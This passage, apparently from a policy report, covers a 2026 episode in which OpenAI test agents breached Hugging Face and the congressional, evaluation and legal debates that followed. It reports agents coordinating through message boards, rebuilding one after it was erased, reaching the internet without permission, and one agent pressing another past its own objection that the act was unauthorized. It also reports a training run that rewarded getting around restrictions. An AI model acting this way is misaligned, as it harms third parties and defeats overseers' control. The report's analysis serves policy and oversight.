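This observation was about one model and does not show that investigators can no longer read what models write. The agents in the Hugging Face attack wrote in clipped, jargon-filled English, and METR understood enough of it to explain why they joined, though it was unsure what some passages meant. Both investigations relied on this text. If models stopped reasoning in readable language, investigators would know what the agents had done but would have much less evidence of why. Hobbhahn said there was no reliable technical solution. Training another model to translate seemed "very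 brittle" to him because people would have to trust the translator.

He also argued that AI abilities are growing faster than the tools for controlling them. When asked to speed up the code for training a small model, Claude made it three times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. This large gain in ability doesn't show how much monitoring improved over the same period.

Hobbhahn forecast that leading laboratories could have fully automated AI researchers within two years. He called the recent incidents "warning shots" and said that next time "we may not be so lucky". He recommended independent evaluation throughout a model's development, closer monitoring, and keeping models' reasoning open to inspection. Apollo offers a monitoring product, so it could benefit if companies followed his advice on monitoring.

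#### Kokotajlo on AI that builds AI

Daniel Kokotajlo used to forecast AI's future at OpenAI and resigned partly because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He now leads the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. He told senators that AI systems already write almost all the code at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the companies are starting to train AI to do the whole research process. His opening remarks, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, give no source for the first claim. Hobbhahn cited a lower figure from Anthropic, that Claude leads 26 per cent of the company's internal AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Both claims can be true, because writing code is only part of research.

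Kokotajlo also described companies putting "AIs in charge of making the AIs that make the AIs", and guessed that there was about a 50 per cent chance of them automating the whole research process by the end of 2028. He said they would then have swarms of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. People, who now manage AI workers, would become more like a board of directors, relying on explanations written by AI systems.

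The attack supports one step in this argument by showing that about a thousand agents can coordinate for days inside a leading AI company before its staff understand what is happening. It cannot show when research will be automated, or whether companies would by then be able to monitor much larger groups of agents well enough. Kokotajlo presented his date as a personal guess, and it should be treated as one.

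The senators responded mostly by discussing China. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, feared that slowing down would put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not accept similar limits. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, was sure that China would not pause. Gallego doubted that a government that severely restricts the internet and social media would allow rogue agents to operate in its own economy. His point weakens the assumption that China would accept any risk to get ahead, but a government can restrict agents at home and still race to build more capable ones.

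### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Many in Congress and the press say that the agents "went rogue". The Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) uses the phrase and adds that a human who did the same would have committed a felony. At a House Oversight hearing on 2 December 2026, Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the nonprofit Abundance Institute, objected to this description. He said that the Hugging Face incident and others like it "trace back to human decisions", because people had designed the test environments, issued the credentials, set the objectives and supervised the runs.

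Considerable evidence supports his view. OpenAI chose to run its most capable hacking agents with weaker safeguards, gave some of them tasks they could not solve, and connected them all to the same internal service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company also missed warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how important this was, and the company resumed the tests after fixing only part of the problem.

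Chilson was less accurate about credentials. OpenAI gave the agents permission to install software, but it did not give them the Hugging Face logins, which they found on the public internet.

The best reply is that human decisions explain how the agents were able to break in but not why they did. OpenAI itself describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". After the company erased the first message board, the agents built another. Some also recognised in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused, but another agent then set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead.

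The model mattered as well as the test environment. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the same evaluation and accounted for only about a twentieth of the activity, though this comparison is rough because it doesn't adjust for how many agents ran on each model or how long they worked. OpenAI also found that a training run that contributed to the internal model had rewarded attempts to get around restrictions, and that these attempts became more common during the run. People ran that training, so Chilson could fairly count it among the human decisions, but nobody had decided to teach the model to break out. If the tendency also appears when customers use the model, a company can't correct it through better test environments alone.

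The two sides disagree over the word, but both accept that no person ordered the attack, and neither holds the software accountable for it. Chilson wants the law to require reasonable care from those who run such tests and to hold them responsible when they fail. Hawley wants companies to pay for damage their agents cause. Maxwell Frost, who favours tighter regulation than Chilson does, told the December hearing that companies cannot call their models too unpredictable to control "if they leave gaps in their own systems".

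They disagree about how much improving test design would achieve. Stronger isolation and closer supervision should prevent a repeat if the human decisions were the whole cause, but developers also have to change how they train models if the model's own tendencies contributed. OpenAI is doing both, with more isolated test environments and stricter requirements on how its models behave during training. Nobody can determine from its records how much each cause contributed, and the outside reviewers were not allowed to judge its safeguards. Congress therefore has to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of the human decisions, which are central to Chilson's argument.

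## What a demonstration proves and what it does not

A demonstration can disprove a claim that something never happens. Lobbyists had told one congressional office that guardrails prevented dangerous answers, and CivAI's app needed only one such answer to refute them. A demonstration is much weaker evidence of how often something happens, or of how much it helps an attacker. Members can get closer to that by asking four questions:

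1. Does the AI system add anything to what a search engine or a skilled person already provides?
2. Does the test setting resemble a real target that somebody is defending?
3. Was the run typical, or did the presenter select it?
4. Can someone independent repeat it?

| Question | NCITE session, April 2026 | Equifax simulation, July 2025 | Mythos demonstration, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the AI add anything? | Unknown; no published comparison with a search engine | Partly known; the paper compares models with and without the added software | Unknown; no published comparison from the session |
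| Does the setting resemble a defended target? | There was no target, because the models only wrote text | Realistic layout, but no defenders | Unknown |
| Was the run typical? | Members chose the requests, but the organisers chose the models | One recorded run, though the paper covers 40 networks | Unknown |
| Can someone independent repeat it? | No, because the organisers concealed the models' names | Largely, because the paper and code are public | Not the session itself, though a UK government body has tested the model |
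| Main source | House Homeland Security Committee | Singer and colleagues | CyberScoop |

The Equifax simulation does best on these questions, but only because of the research paper behind it. Members who saw only the video could not have answered the last two. NCITE let members type whatever they liked, which at least makes a staged result unlikely.

### Uplift and the trial with 153 novices

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much more a person achieves with an AI model than with the tools they already had. To measure it, they need two similar groups that attempt the same task, one with the model and one without. NCITE's comparison of an abliterated model with one that refuses measures the effect of safeguards, not uplift, because someone who gets a refusal can still use a search engine.

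The largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory found little uplift. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet without AI or the internet plus the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with their safety filters off. For eight weeks they worked alone on tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

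Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

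They later pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI making success anywhere from about a quarter less likely to more than two and a half times as likely. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded with it and 55 per cent without. Those with AI also succeeded about six days sooner. When participants had to assemble DNA, the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

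This is a good reason not to treat CivAI's demonstration as proof that a novice could make a pathogen. Even correct written instructions leave out much of the manual skill, and participants apparently learned some of it better from videos. The trial is much less informative about trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. It also used models that are now more than a year old. But the trial was easier than a real attempt, because the laboratory supplied equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain.

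The finding does not apply to most of NCITE's scenarios either, because planning a kidnapping takes no laboratory technique. Tech Against Terrorism's comparison of models with web searches is closer to those scenarios, but it graded the models' output rather than what people managed to do with it.

How much a model helps a hacker depends on which skill it supplies. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a software flaw from writing code that exploits it. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 tests, most of which measured exploit writing. Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos that Anthropic announced, came out about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of three to 13 months.

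Epoch was less sure about Mythos's ability to find flaws. At 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record in May 2026 was 262 per cent above its 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to organisations that used Mythos to look for vulnerabilities, so more searching could explain much of the rise. The lead maintainer of Curl, whose team had already used several AI scanners, saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced problems than those tools had. In Curl, Mythos reported one real flaw and four false alarms.

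The committee aide said members saw AI find and reason about flaws in May. If so, they saw the skill in which Mythos's advantage over earlier models is hardest to establish. Only Garbarino's unconfirmed story about emptied bank accounts concerns the other skill.

### The UK's practice networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published much more about what Mythos can do. It tests models on "ranges", simulated networks built for practice attacks. One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 runs in April 2026 and completed 22 steps on average. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version finished it in 6 of 10 runs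 in May.

Ten runs leave a lot of uncertainty. If every run has the same chance of success and no run affects another, three successes in ten give a 95 per cent interval of roughly 7 to 65 per cent for the true success rate. A model with a true rate of 7 per cent would succeed three or more times in only about one in 40 sets of ten runs, and one with a true rate of 65 per cent would succeed three times or fewer about as rarely.

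For six successes in ten, the interval is roughly 26 to 88 per cent, which overlaps widely with the first. If both versions had a true success rate of 45 per cent, the average of the two results, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. These runs therefore do not prove that the newer version was better. There is other evidence that it was, since it also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had never done.

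A single live success is even weaker evidence. By the same method, it is compatible with a true success rate as low as 2.5 per cent. With recordings, the presenter can also choose which run to show. If a model succeeds 30 per cent of the time and the presenter records ten runs, the chance that at least one succeeds is 97 per cent. Nothing suggests that Anthropic picked its Equifax video this way, and the published results make it unlikely, but members could have asked how many runs came before it.

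It also helps to record the exact version of the model tested. Epoch found that some people who thought Mythos Preview was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were looking at results from an early version, which was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave to customers in April.

The Last Ones leaves out much of what makes a real attack difficult. The attacker starts with access to the network, which has no active defenders or defensive tools. The model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

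In December 2026 AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy, which had strong security controls and no deliberately planted attack route. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The objection that these models can beat only weak networks is therefore out of date.

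The result has important limits. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and switched off a Windows protection that worked poorly in the simulation. A mistake in the network's router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Above all, the range had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to the attack, so the test could not show whether a security team would notice an intruder within 15 hours.

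Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also said in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results were no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and thought it "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British companies unaided. He expects open-weight models to reach similar abilities during 2027.

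Irregular, which tests models for their hacking ability, evaluated GPT-6 Astra separately in September 2026. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. This need not contradict AISI's result, because the two testers used different targets and may not mean the same thing by "hardened". Irregular also measured how well the model avoids detection, the skill that matters most against an alert defender. Astra barely improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in these tasks, succeeding in 52 per cent compared with Sol's 51 per cent, although it reached 100 per cent in simulated network attacks.

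Defenders can use better models too. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) compares how AI attackers perform on the same networks with and without an active defender. Without one, the attackers succeeded in 41 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the scenario. Those rates are a poor guide to how often attackers would succeed against a defender with an equally good model.

### Three seconds or thirty

AISI reports its results with a description of the test and the number of runs. For closed sessions, the public has to rely on participants' memories and on news stories that repeat one another.

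After NCITE's session in April, Garbarino told reporters that a model had taken under three seconds to explain how to kidnap a member of Congress. Two months later, Raw Story's *GOP rep terrified after 'closed-door demo' of new tech* (2026) cited a Punchbowl News report that gave the time as 30 seconds. Raw Story also presented the kidnapping plan as part of a demonstration by Anthropic, but the Punchbowl sentence it quotes attributes the plan only to "one unspecified model".

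Garbarino may have seen two similar demonstrations, but it seems more likely that somebody merged two sessions, because NCITE and Anthropic both met the committee in the same week in April and some news stories covered the meetings together. News' *OpenAI, Anthropic brief US House Committee over new AI models* (2026) described them separately, but a hurried reader could easily have combined them.

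The difference in time hardly matters because neither figure shows whether the plan would have worked, but it matters a great deal who presented the plan. A plan from an abliterated model is evidence about software that anyone can download. If the plan came from Anthropic's own model, either the model's safeguards had failed or the company had removed them for the demonstration, and Congress would have reason to ask which had happened.

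Accounts can also become exaggerated even when a written record is available. The Politico story that the House Homeland Security Committee reprinted in April calls the espionage campaign that used Claude "the first documented case of a fully automated cyberattack". Four months earlier, the committee's own witness, Logan Graham, had told it in writing that people did some of the work and approved the important steps.

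Committee staff could prevent some of this by keeping a private record of the models, requests and answers from each session and later checking members' recollections against it.

### What the presenters stand to gain

Anthropic sells the models it warns about, so a frightening demonstration also advertises them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, made this complaint in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, the day after the company announced Mythos. He wrote that "we were played", partly because the test had switched off a protection that real software would have. His criticism of the test was fair, and he accepted that it was a proof of concept. But he called Mythos only incrementally better than recent models, which fits poorly with Epoch's later findings on exploits.

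Companies do not always gain from alarm. Meserole, whose Frontier Model Forum represents leading developers, told Congress in June that cyber risks are "easy to sensationalize and overstate". To show that the new models were no surprise, he cited a forecast that leading models would score 87 per cent on a programming test by early 2026. Most scored about 80 per cent, and Mythos scored 93. Yet AISI had reported in May that Mythos and GPT-5.5 were well ahead of AISI's trend for hacking tasks. A developer may want customers to think its model is extraordinary and legislators to think it is predictable, and the choice of test can support either impression.

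Researchers and campaigners have interests too. NCITE depends on money from the Department of Homeland Security, which the host committee oversees, and an alarming session helps justify NCITE's work. CivAI wants stricter rules for powerful open-weight models. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the Hong trial and had a representative on the trial's advisory board, and a finding of little uplift suits the Forum's members. There is no sign that any of these interests distorted the results. The Hong trial also had less room for distortion, because the researchers publicly registered their main measure of success before the participants started.

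These precautions do not help if the presenter decides what Congress sees. In September 2026, ten House members from both parties wrote to their leaders that Congress cannot rely on companies' "self-selected public reporting" of incidents, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. The same objection applies to demonstrations, because a company is unlikely to volunteer one that makes its controls look bad.

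The best argument for demonstrations is that members learn things from them that they do not learn from reports. Written evidence has not been enough. Garbarino told Punchbowl that about 95 per cent of his colleagues do not understand what is going on, and Meserole found awareness among policymakers "relatively low", even though much of the evidence he cited had been public for a year or more.

But many members were already worried about Mythos at the House Oversight roundtable six days before NCITE's session, according to AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). A demonstration can add an understanding of how a threat works, and the April session had mixed success at this. August Pfluger came out of it saying that "guardrails need to be attached" and that Congress should work with industry, A News reported. Yet the developers of the models he had just used could no longer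 attach guardrails to them.

NCITE could make such a session more informative by adding a second laptop with a search engine and no AI, and letting members try the same request on both. Members could then see how much the model had added, though they still would not learn whether a plan would work.

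## Who is liable when an AI agent causes harm

At the Senate hearing on rogue AI, Josh Hawley repeatedly raised the question of who should pay when an agent does damage. No federal statute deals specifically with this, according to *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the American law firm Dickinson Wright. Nobody can sue or imprison an agent, so a court has to look for a person or company behind it, which might be the model's developer, the vendor that built a product around it, the business that runs it or the employee who gave it a task. Blaming the software has not worked well so far. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada to what its chatbot had told a customer, although the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own answer.

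### What each kind of liability requires

To establish criminal liability, a prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant did something the law forbids, with the state of mind the law specifies, usually intent or knowledge. Some crimes require only recklessness, which means consciously ignoring a serious risk.

The other three kinds are civil, and the claimant only has to show that their case is more likely true than not. *Panel* (Keith, 2026), a report on a Congressional Internet Caucus discussion, sets out the elements of negligence. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused an injury the law recognises.

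To win a product liability claim, a plaintiff must show that a product was defective in its manufacture, design or warnings, and that the defect caused an injury. Courts have not settled whether an AI system is a product, but in 2025 a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies go forward.

Under strict liability, it does not matter how careful the defendant was. The claimant must show that the rule covers the activity or the type of harm, and that the activity caused the damage. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* gives blasting with dynamite as a standard example, because debris may land somewhere unexpected whatever precautions the blasters take.

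Lawyers often call product liability strict because the buyer of a badly made item need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. But claims about design usually depend on whether a safer design was reasonable, which is close to asking whether the manufacturer took enough care. An agent that breaks into other people's systems would normally be a design problem, so classifying AI as a product would not by itself make developers pay for all the damage their agents do.

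### The federal hacking law and intent

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, contains four offences that might apply to an intrusion by an AI agent. It protects practically any computer connected to the internet, and the "person" who commits an offence can be a company.

| Offence | What the person must do | Required state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Taking information | Access a computer without authorisation, or go beyond authorised access, and obtain information | Intends the access |
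| Sending harmful code | Transmit a program or command that causes damage | Knows of the transmission and intends the damage |
| Reckless damage | Access a computer without authorisation and cause damage | Intends the access and is reckless about the damage |
| Damage and loss | Access a computer without authorisation and cause damage and loss | Intends the access |

All four require intent at some point. The Act mentions recklessness only for damage that follows a deliberate break-in. Johnson notes that in many of the reported agent incidents, no human had asked for or suggested hacking. OpenAI had told its agents to attack programs in its own test, but this hardly helps a prosecutor, because a company may authorise attacks on its own systems. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended the agents to access Hugging Face.

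Some of the agents' reasoning described their own actions as out of bounds. If human employees had known they were acting out of bounds, the law would often treat their employer as knowing it too. But the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, classifies a computer program as its user's instrument, not an agent in the legal sense. Dickinson Wright points out that this makes it harder for companies to deny responsibility for what their software does. In a hacking case it may also protect them, because an instrument has no knowledge or intent that a court could attribute to its owner.

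A prosecutor might argue instead that the company was wilfully blind. Under the Supreme Court's standard, the defendant must have believed that a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. Restarting a test after an incomplete repair, as OpenAI did in July, could be careless or even reckless without meeting that standard.

Victims can also sue under the CFAA, typically if they have lost at least $5,000. They must still prove a violation of the Act, so they face the same problem of proving intent. They also cannot use the Act to sue over negligently designed software.

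### Three cases

No American court is known to have decided who is liable when an AI agent carries out an intrusion. The table shows how the general rules apply in three situations.

| | A user directs an agent to hack | An agent leaves its developer's test environment | A third party hijacks an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal liability under the CFAA | The user | Probably nobody | The hijacker |
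| Negligence | Perhaps the developer, for weak safeguards | The developer | The business running the agent, perhaps the developer |
| Product liability | Perhaps the developer | Probably nobody, if the model was never supplied to anyone | The developer or vendor |
| Strict liability, if the law imposed it | The user or developer, depending on the wording | The developer | The business or developer, depending on the wording |
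| What remains doubtful | Whether the user's crime relieves the developer | What the company knew, and whether financial loss is enough | Whether a safer design was available |

The hackers who used Claude for espionage chose the targets, so they are as guilty as if they had used any other hacking tool. But if they work for the Chinese state, as Anthropic believes, they are unlikely ever to appear in an American court, and a victim may prefer to sue Anthropic. The company could answer that somebody else's deliberate crime caused the harm. Courts are less receptive to this defence when the crime was foreseeable, and a developer that publishes reports on the misuse of its models would struggle to argue that it was not. Speakers at the panel Keith attended worried about attacks using open-source models that several people had altered. The defence is stronger in such cases, because the original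 developer can say that the attacker used something materially different from what it released.

In the second situation, negligence fits best. A claimant could point out that OpenAI ran the agents without its usual safeguards and missed warnings in May. The claimant could also cite OpenAI's own claim that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the attack, which suggests that an available precaution would have worked. The injury may be harder to establish, because courts in many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, and much of a hacked company's loss is the cost of investigating and repairing its systems.

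Product liability fits this case badly, even though senators often called agents products. It applies to things a company sells or otherwise supplies, and OpenAI had not released the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

When a third party hijacks an agent through prompt injection, the hijacker has committed a crime but may be impossible to find. The business that ran the agent is a victim, but it may also be sued, for example by customers whose files the agent leaked. They could argue that the business gave the agent more access than it needed. A claim against the developer would often require proof of a reasonable alternative design, which is difficult while no tested model resists every injection. A claimant would do better to challenge the product's default permissions than the model's failure to recognise the injection.

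Contracts may determine who pays for the harm. Dickinson Wright describes one large AI provider whose new commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a clause can allocate liability between the provider and the customer, but it does not bind a third party whose systems the agent damaged.

### The argument for strict liability

Hawley starts from the principle that "if you break it, you pay for it", which he called standard American law. That is only partly true, since a driver who injures someone without being careless usually owes nothing. Hawley was more accurate when he said, as Krishnan reported, that companies pay if they make "a faulty product". That standard requires a fault, whereas strict liability would make a company pay even if nobody could show one.

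Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor who testified at the same hearing, gave a better reason for going further. Criminal statutes depend on human intent, which may be absent when an agent acts on its own. He accepted that state negligence and product law and the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices could apply. But he told Liu that leaving the question to the courts would produce "a lot of confusing case law". Proving carelessness would also require evidence from inside the company. OpenAI itself published much of the relevant evidence about Hugging Face, but another developer might not.

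The argument also depends on liability changing behaviour. Hawley predicted that companies would "pay a little bit more attention" to how they develop and train models if they had to pay for the results. This is plausible, and strict liability has an advantage over negligence here. A company that must pay for all the damage has a reason to consider whether a dangerous test is worth running at all, not just whether it has taken the usual precautions. The incentive weakens when the possible damage exceeds what the company could pay. For this reason, the Internet Caucus panel discussed compulsory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which covers nuclear accidents.

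Finally, some harms may be so serious that the party creating the risk should bear the cost by default. Ohm therefore limited his proposal to physical injury, death and damage to critical infrastructure. In a statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website, Mackenzie Arnold had made a similar proposal covering attacks on infrastructure and harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Arnold noted that Congress had already imposed strict liability for releasing hazardous chemicals.

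This limit makes Ohm's proposal easier to defend, but it probably excludes the Hugging Face attack, which injured nobody and hit a platform for sharing AI models. For ordinary hacking losses, he instead suggested amending the CFAA to let consumers sue developers and the businesses that run agents, LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. Since the CFAA already allows some private lawsuits, the amendment would achieve little unless it also relaxed the law's intent requirement.

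A court could impose strict liability without waiting for Congress if it found that running such agents was abnormally dangerous. It would have to decide, among other things, whether a serious risk remains even when the operator takes reasonable care. Developers who say that nobody can reliably control these models strengthen the case for strict liability, but saying that better safeguards would have prevented the attack strengthens the case that they were negligent.

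### The argument for using existing law first

At the House Oversight hearing of 2 December 2026, Eric Burlison listed the laws against fraud, theft and unauthorised access and said he wanted to know "where our existing laws are inadequate" before Congress wrote new ones (White, *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*). He also argued that a regulation can take two or three years to develop, by which time the technology will probably look entirely different.

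Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), told the same hearing that the commission should make more use of Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC can already use it to investigate how developers protect data. If the incidents resulted from human decisions, as he argues, courts can ask whether those decisions were reasonable. If current law turned out to give developers too little reason to avoid catastrophes, he would consider "a clearly defined duty to reasonably mitigate grave risks". That would still be a duty of care, so a developer that acted reasonably would not have to pay.

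Section 5 is a limited remedy. A practice counts as unfair only if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation. It can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates the order, but this does little for the first victim. Even so, the FTC confirmed in September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers.

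Hawley and Ohm's answer to Burlison's question is that the CFAA is inadequate when nobody intended the access. They could add that lawsuits also take years, and that a liability rule stays useful longer than a technical regulation because it does not specify which safeguards developers must use.

Chilson's best reply is that a gap in criminal law isn't necessarily a gap in the law as a whole. The intent requirement keeps people from going to prison for accidents, which negligence law exists to handle. He could also point to California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI under general state laws four months after the attack. Ohm agrees with much of this. According to Roll Call, he told senators that the common law is "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations.

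The disagreement is therefore narrower than it sounds. Existing civil law offers plausible claims for intrusions like the one at Hugging Face, and since no court has tested them yet, it makes sense to wait and see how courts rule. Waiting makes much less sense for deaths or a failed power grid, because the first test case would come only after the disaster.

### What Hawley's bill would do

Hawley's own legislation is milder than his slogan. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* summarises a Washington Post article in which he proposed making companies liable when they design agents "in a reckless fashion" and users liable when they deploy them recklessly. Prosecutors could charge a company that knew its agents were capable of crimes and failed to create reasonable safeguards, or a user who knowingly deployed an agent and allowed it to commit crimes. Krishnan described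 Hawley as pushing for "strict developer liability", but this proposal is not strict liability because it depends on fault.

On 1 October 2026 Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the bill as the AI Agent Accountability Act. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* gives the fullest description:

- Operators would come under the CFAA if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss.
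- Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they failed to implement reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack.
- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop operators and developers from committing hacking offences.

The bill would fill the gap in the CFAA because a developer could be liable without intending the access. OpenAI could not deny knowing that its agents could hack, since it was measuring that ability, and a case would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable.

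Two points in the description can't be resolved without the actual text. Hawley's article referred to companies that "know" what their agents can do, whereas "had reason to know" would also cover a company that should have known but didn't. That is close to negligence, a low threshold for a law that Murphy said could send executives to prison. The clause on operators, as described, attributes recklessness to the agent. A court would have to decide whether it means the operator's recklessness, since software cannot consciously ignore a risk in the sense the law normally requires.

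It is doubtful whether the senators have formally introduced the bill. Edward Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* on 1 October that they had. LaCasse wrote a day later that they had announced plans to do so, and Dickinson Wright still called the bill "announced" in November. No bill number or text appears to be public, so the bill is best treated as a proposal. Even if it has been introduced, it would lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

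Hawley had already introduced a broader bill, the AI LEAD Act, with Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, in 2025. It would class AI systems as products and make developers liable for failing to exercise reasonable care, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), which argued that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. Claims under that duty would require proof that the developer was careless, but classing AI as a product could also allow claims that do not.

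### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that the agents had not hacked, filed the first known lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack. It sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, acted after Hugging Face indicated that it would not sue and Nvidia agreed to buy the company, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026).

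LASST relies on California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else's computer to be accessed. The wording about causing access fits a case involving an agent better than the CFAA does, but the company must still have acted knowingly. According to *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026), LASST says that OpenAI knew its agents were "running amok". OpenAI staff had seen agents reach the internet in May, but OpenAI says it did not discover the attack on Hugging Face until a week after it had ended. The court may therefore have to decide whether knowing that agents were escaping is enough, or whether OpenAI had to know which computers they were entering.

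A California law in force since January 2026 bars developers and users of AI from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". This takes away one possible defence for OpenAI, which the nonprofit LASST is suing over its agents' Hugging Face breach, but it does not establish that OpenAI knew anything. The law also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), so OpenAI could argue that its agents did not harm LASST.

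The most obvious weakness in LASST's case is its right to sue. It sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private party sue over a company's unlawful conduct only if that party has lost money or property. LASST says its loss was the dozens of hours its staff diverted from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the attack. In a 2023 case between the California Medical Association and the insurer Aetna, the California Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as a sufficient loss, provided that the work was separate from the lawsuit.

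LASST is asking for a court order forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's systems without authorisation, including through agents. It is not seeking damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" and was contesting it in November. No ruling is publicly known.

California's own case does not face the same obstacle, because the attorney general can sue under the Unfair Competition Law without having lost anything. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the case in the same court on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community. He wants changes to how the company operates, the surrender of any profits from unlawful conduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

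Bonta called the attack "one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that these are more than 80 occasions when OpenAI itself reported losing control of agents during tests, not confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. That could matter if the court compares OpenAI's precautions with those of its competitors, though it would not excuse carelessness.

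## Testing, incident reporting and the power to shut a model down

Members of Congress have also proposed duties that, unlike liability rules, would apply before anyone has suffered harm, while a developer is building, testing or running a model. Most concern testing before release, access for independent evaluators, incident reports or a government power to restrict or stop a model. None of the proposals has become law.

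### The six proposals

The most detailed proposal began as the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. Its section on frontier models would cover developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to publish reports on their models' risks and submit to audits by private organisations that CAISI certifies, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million a day.

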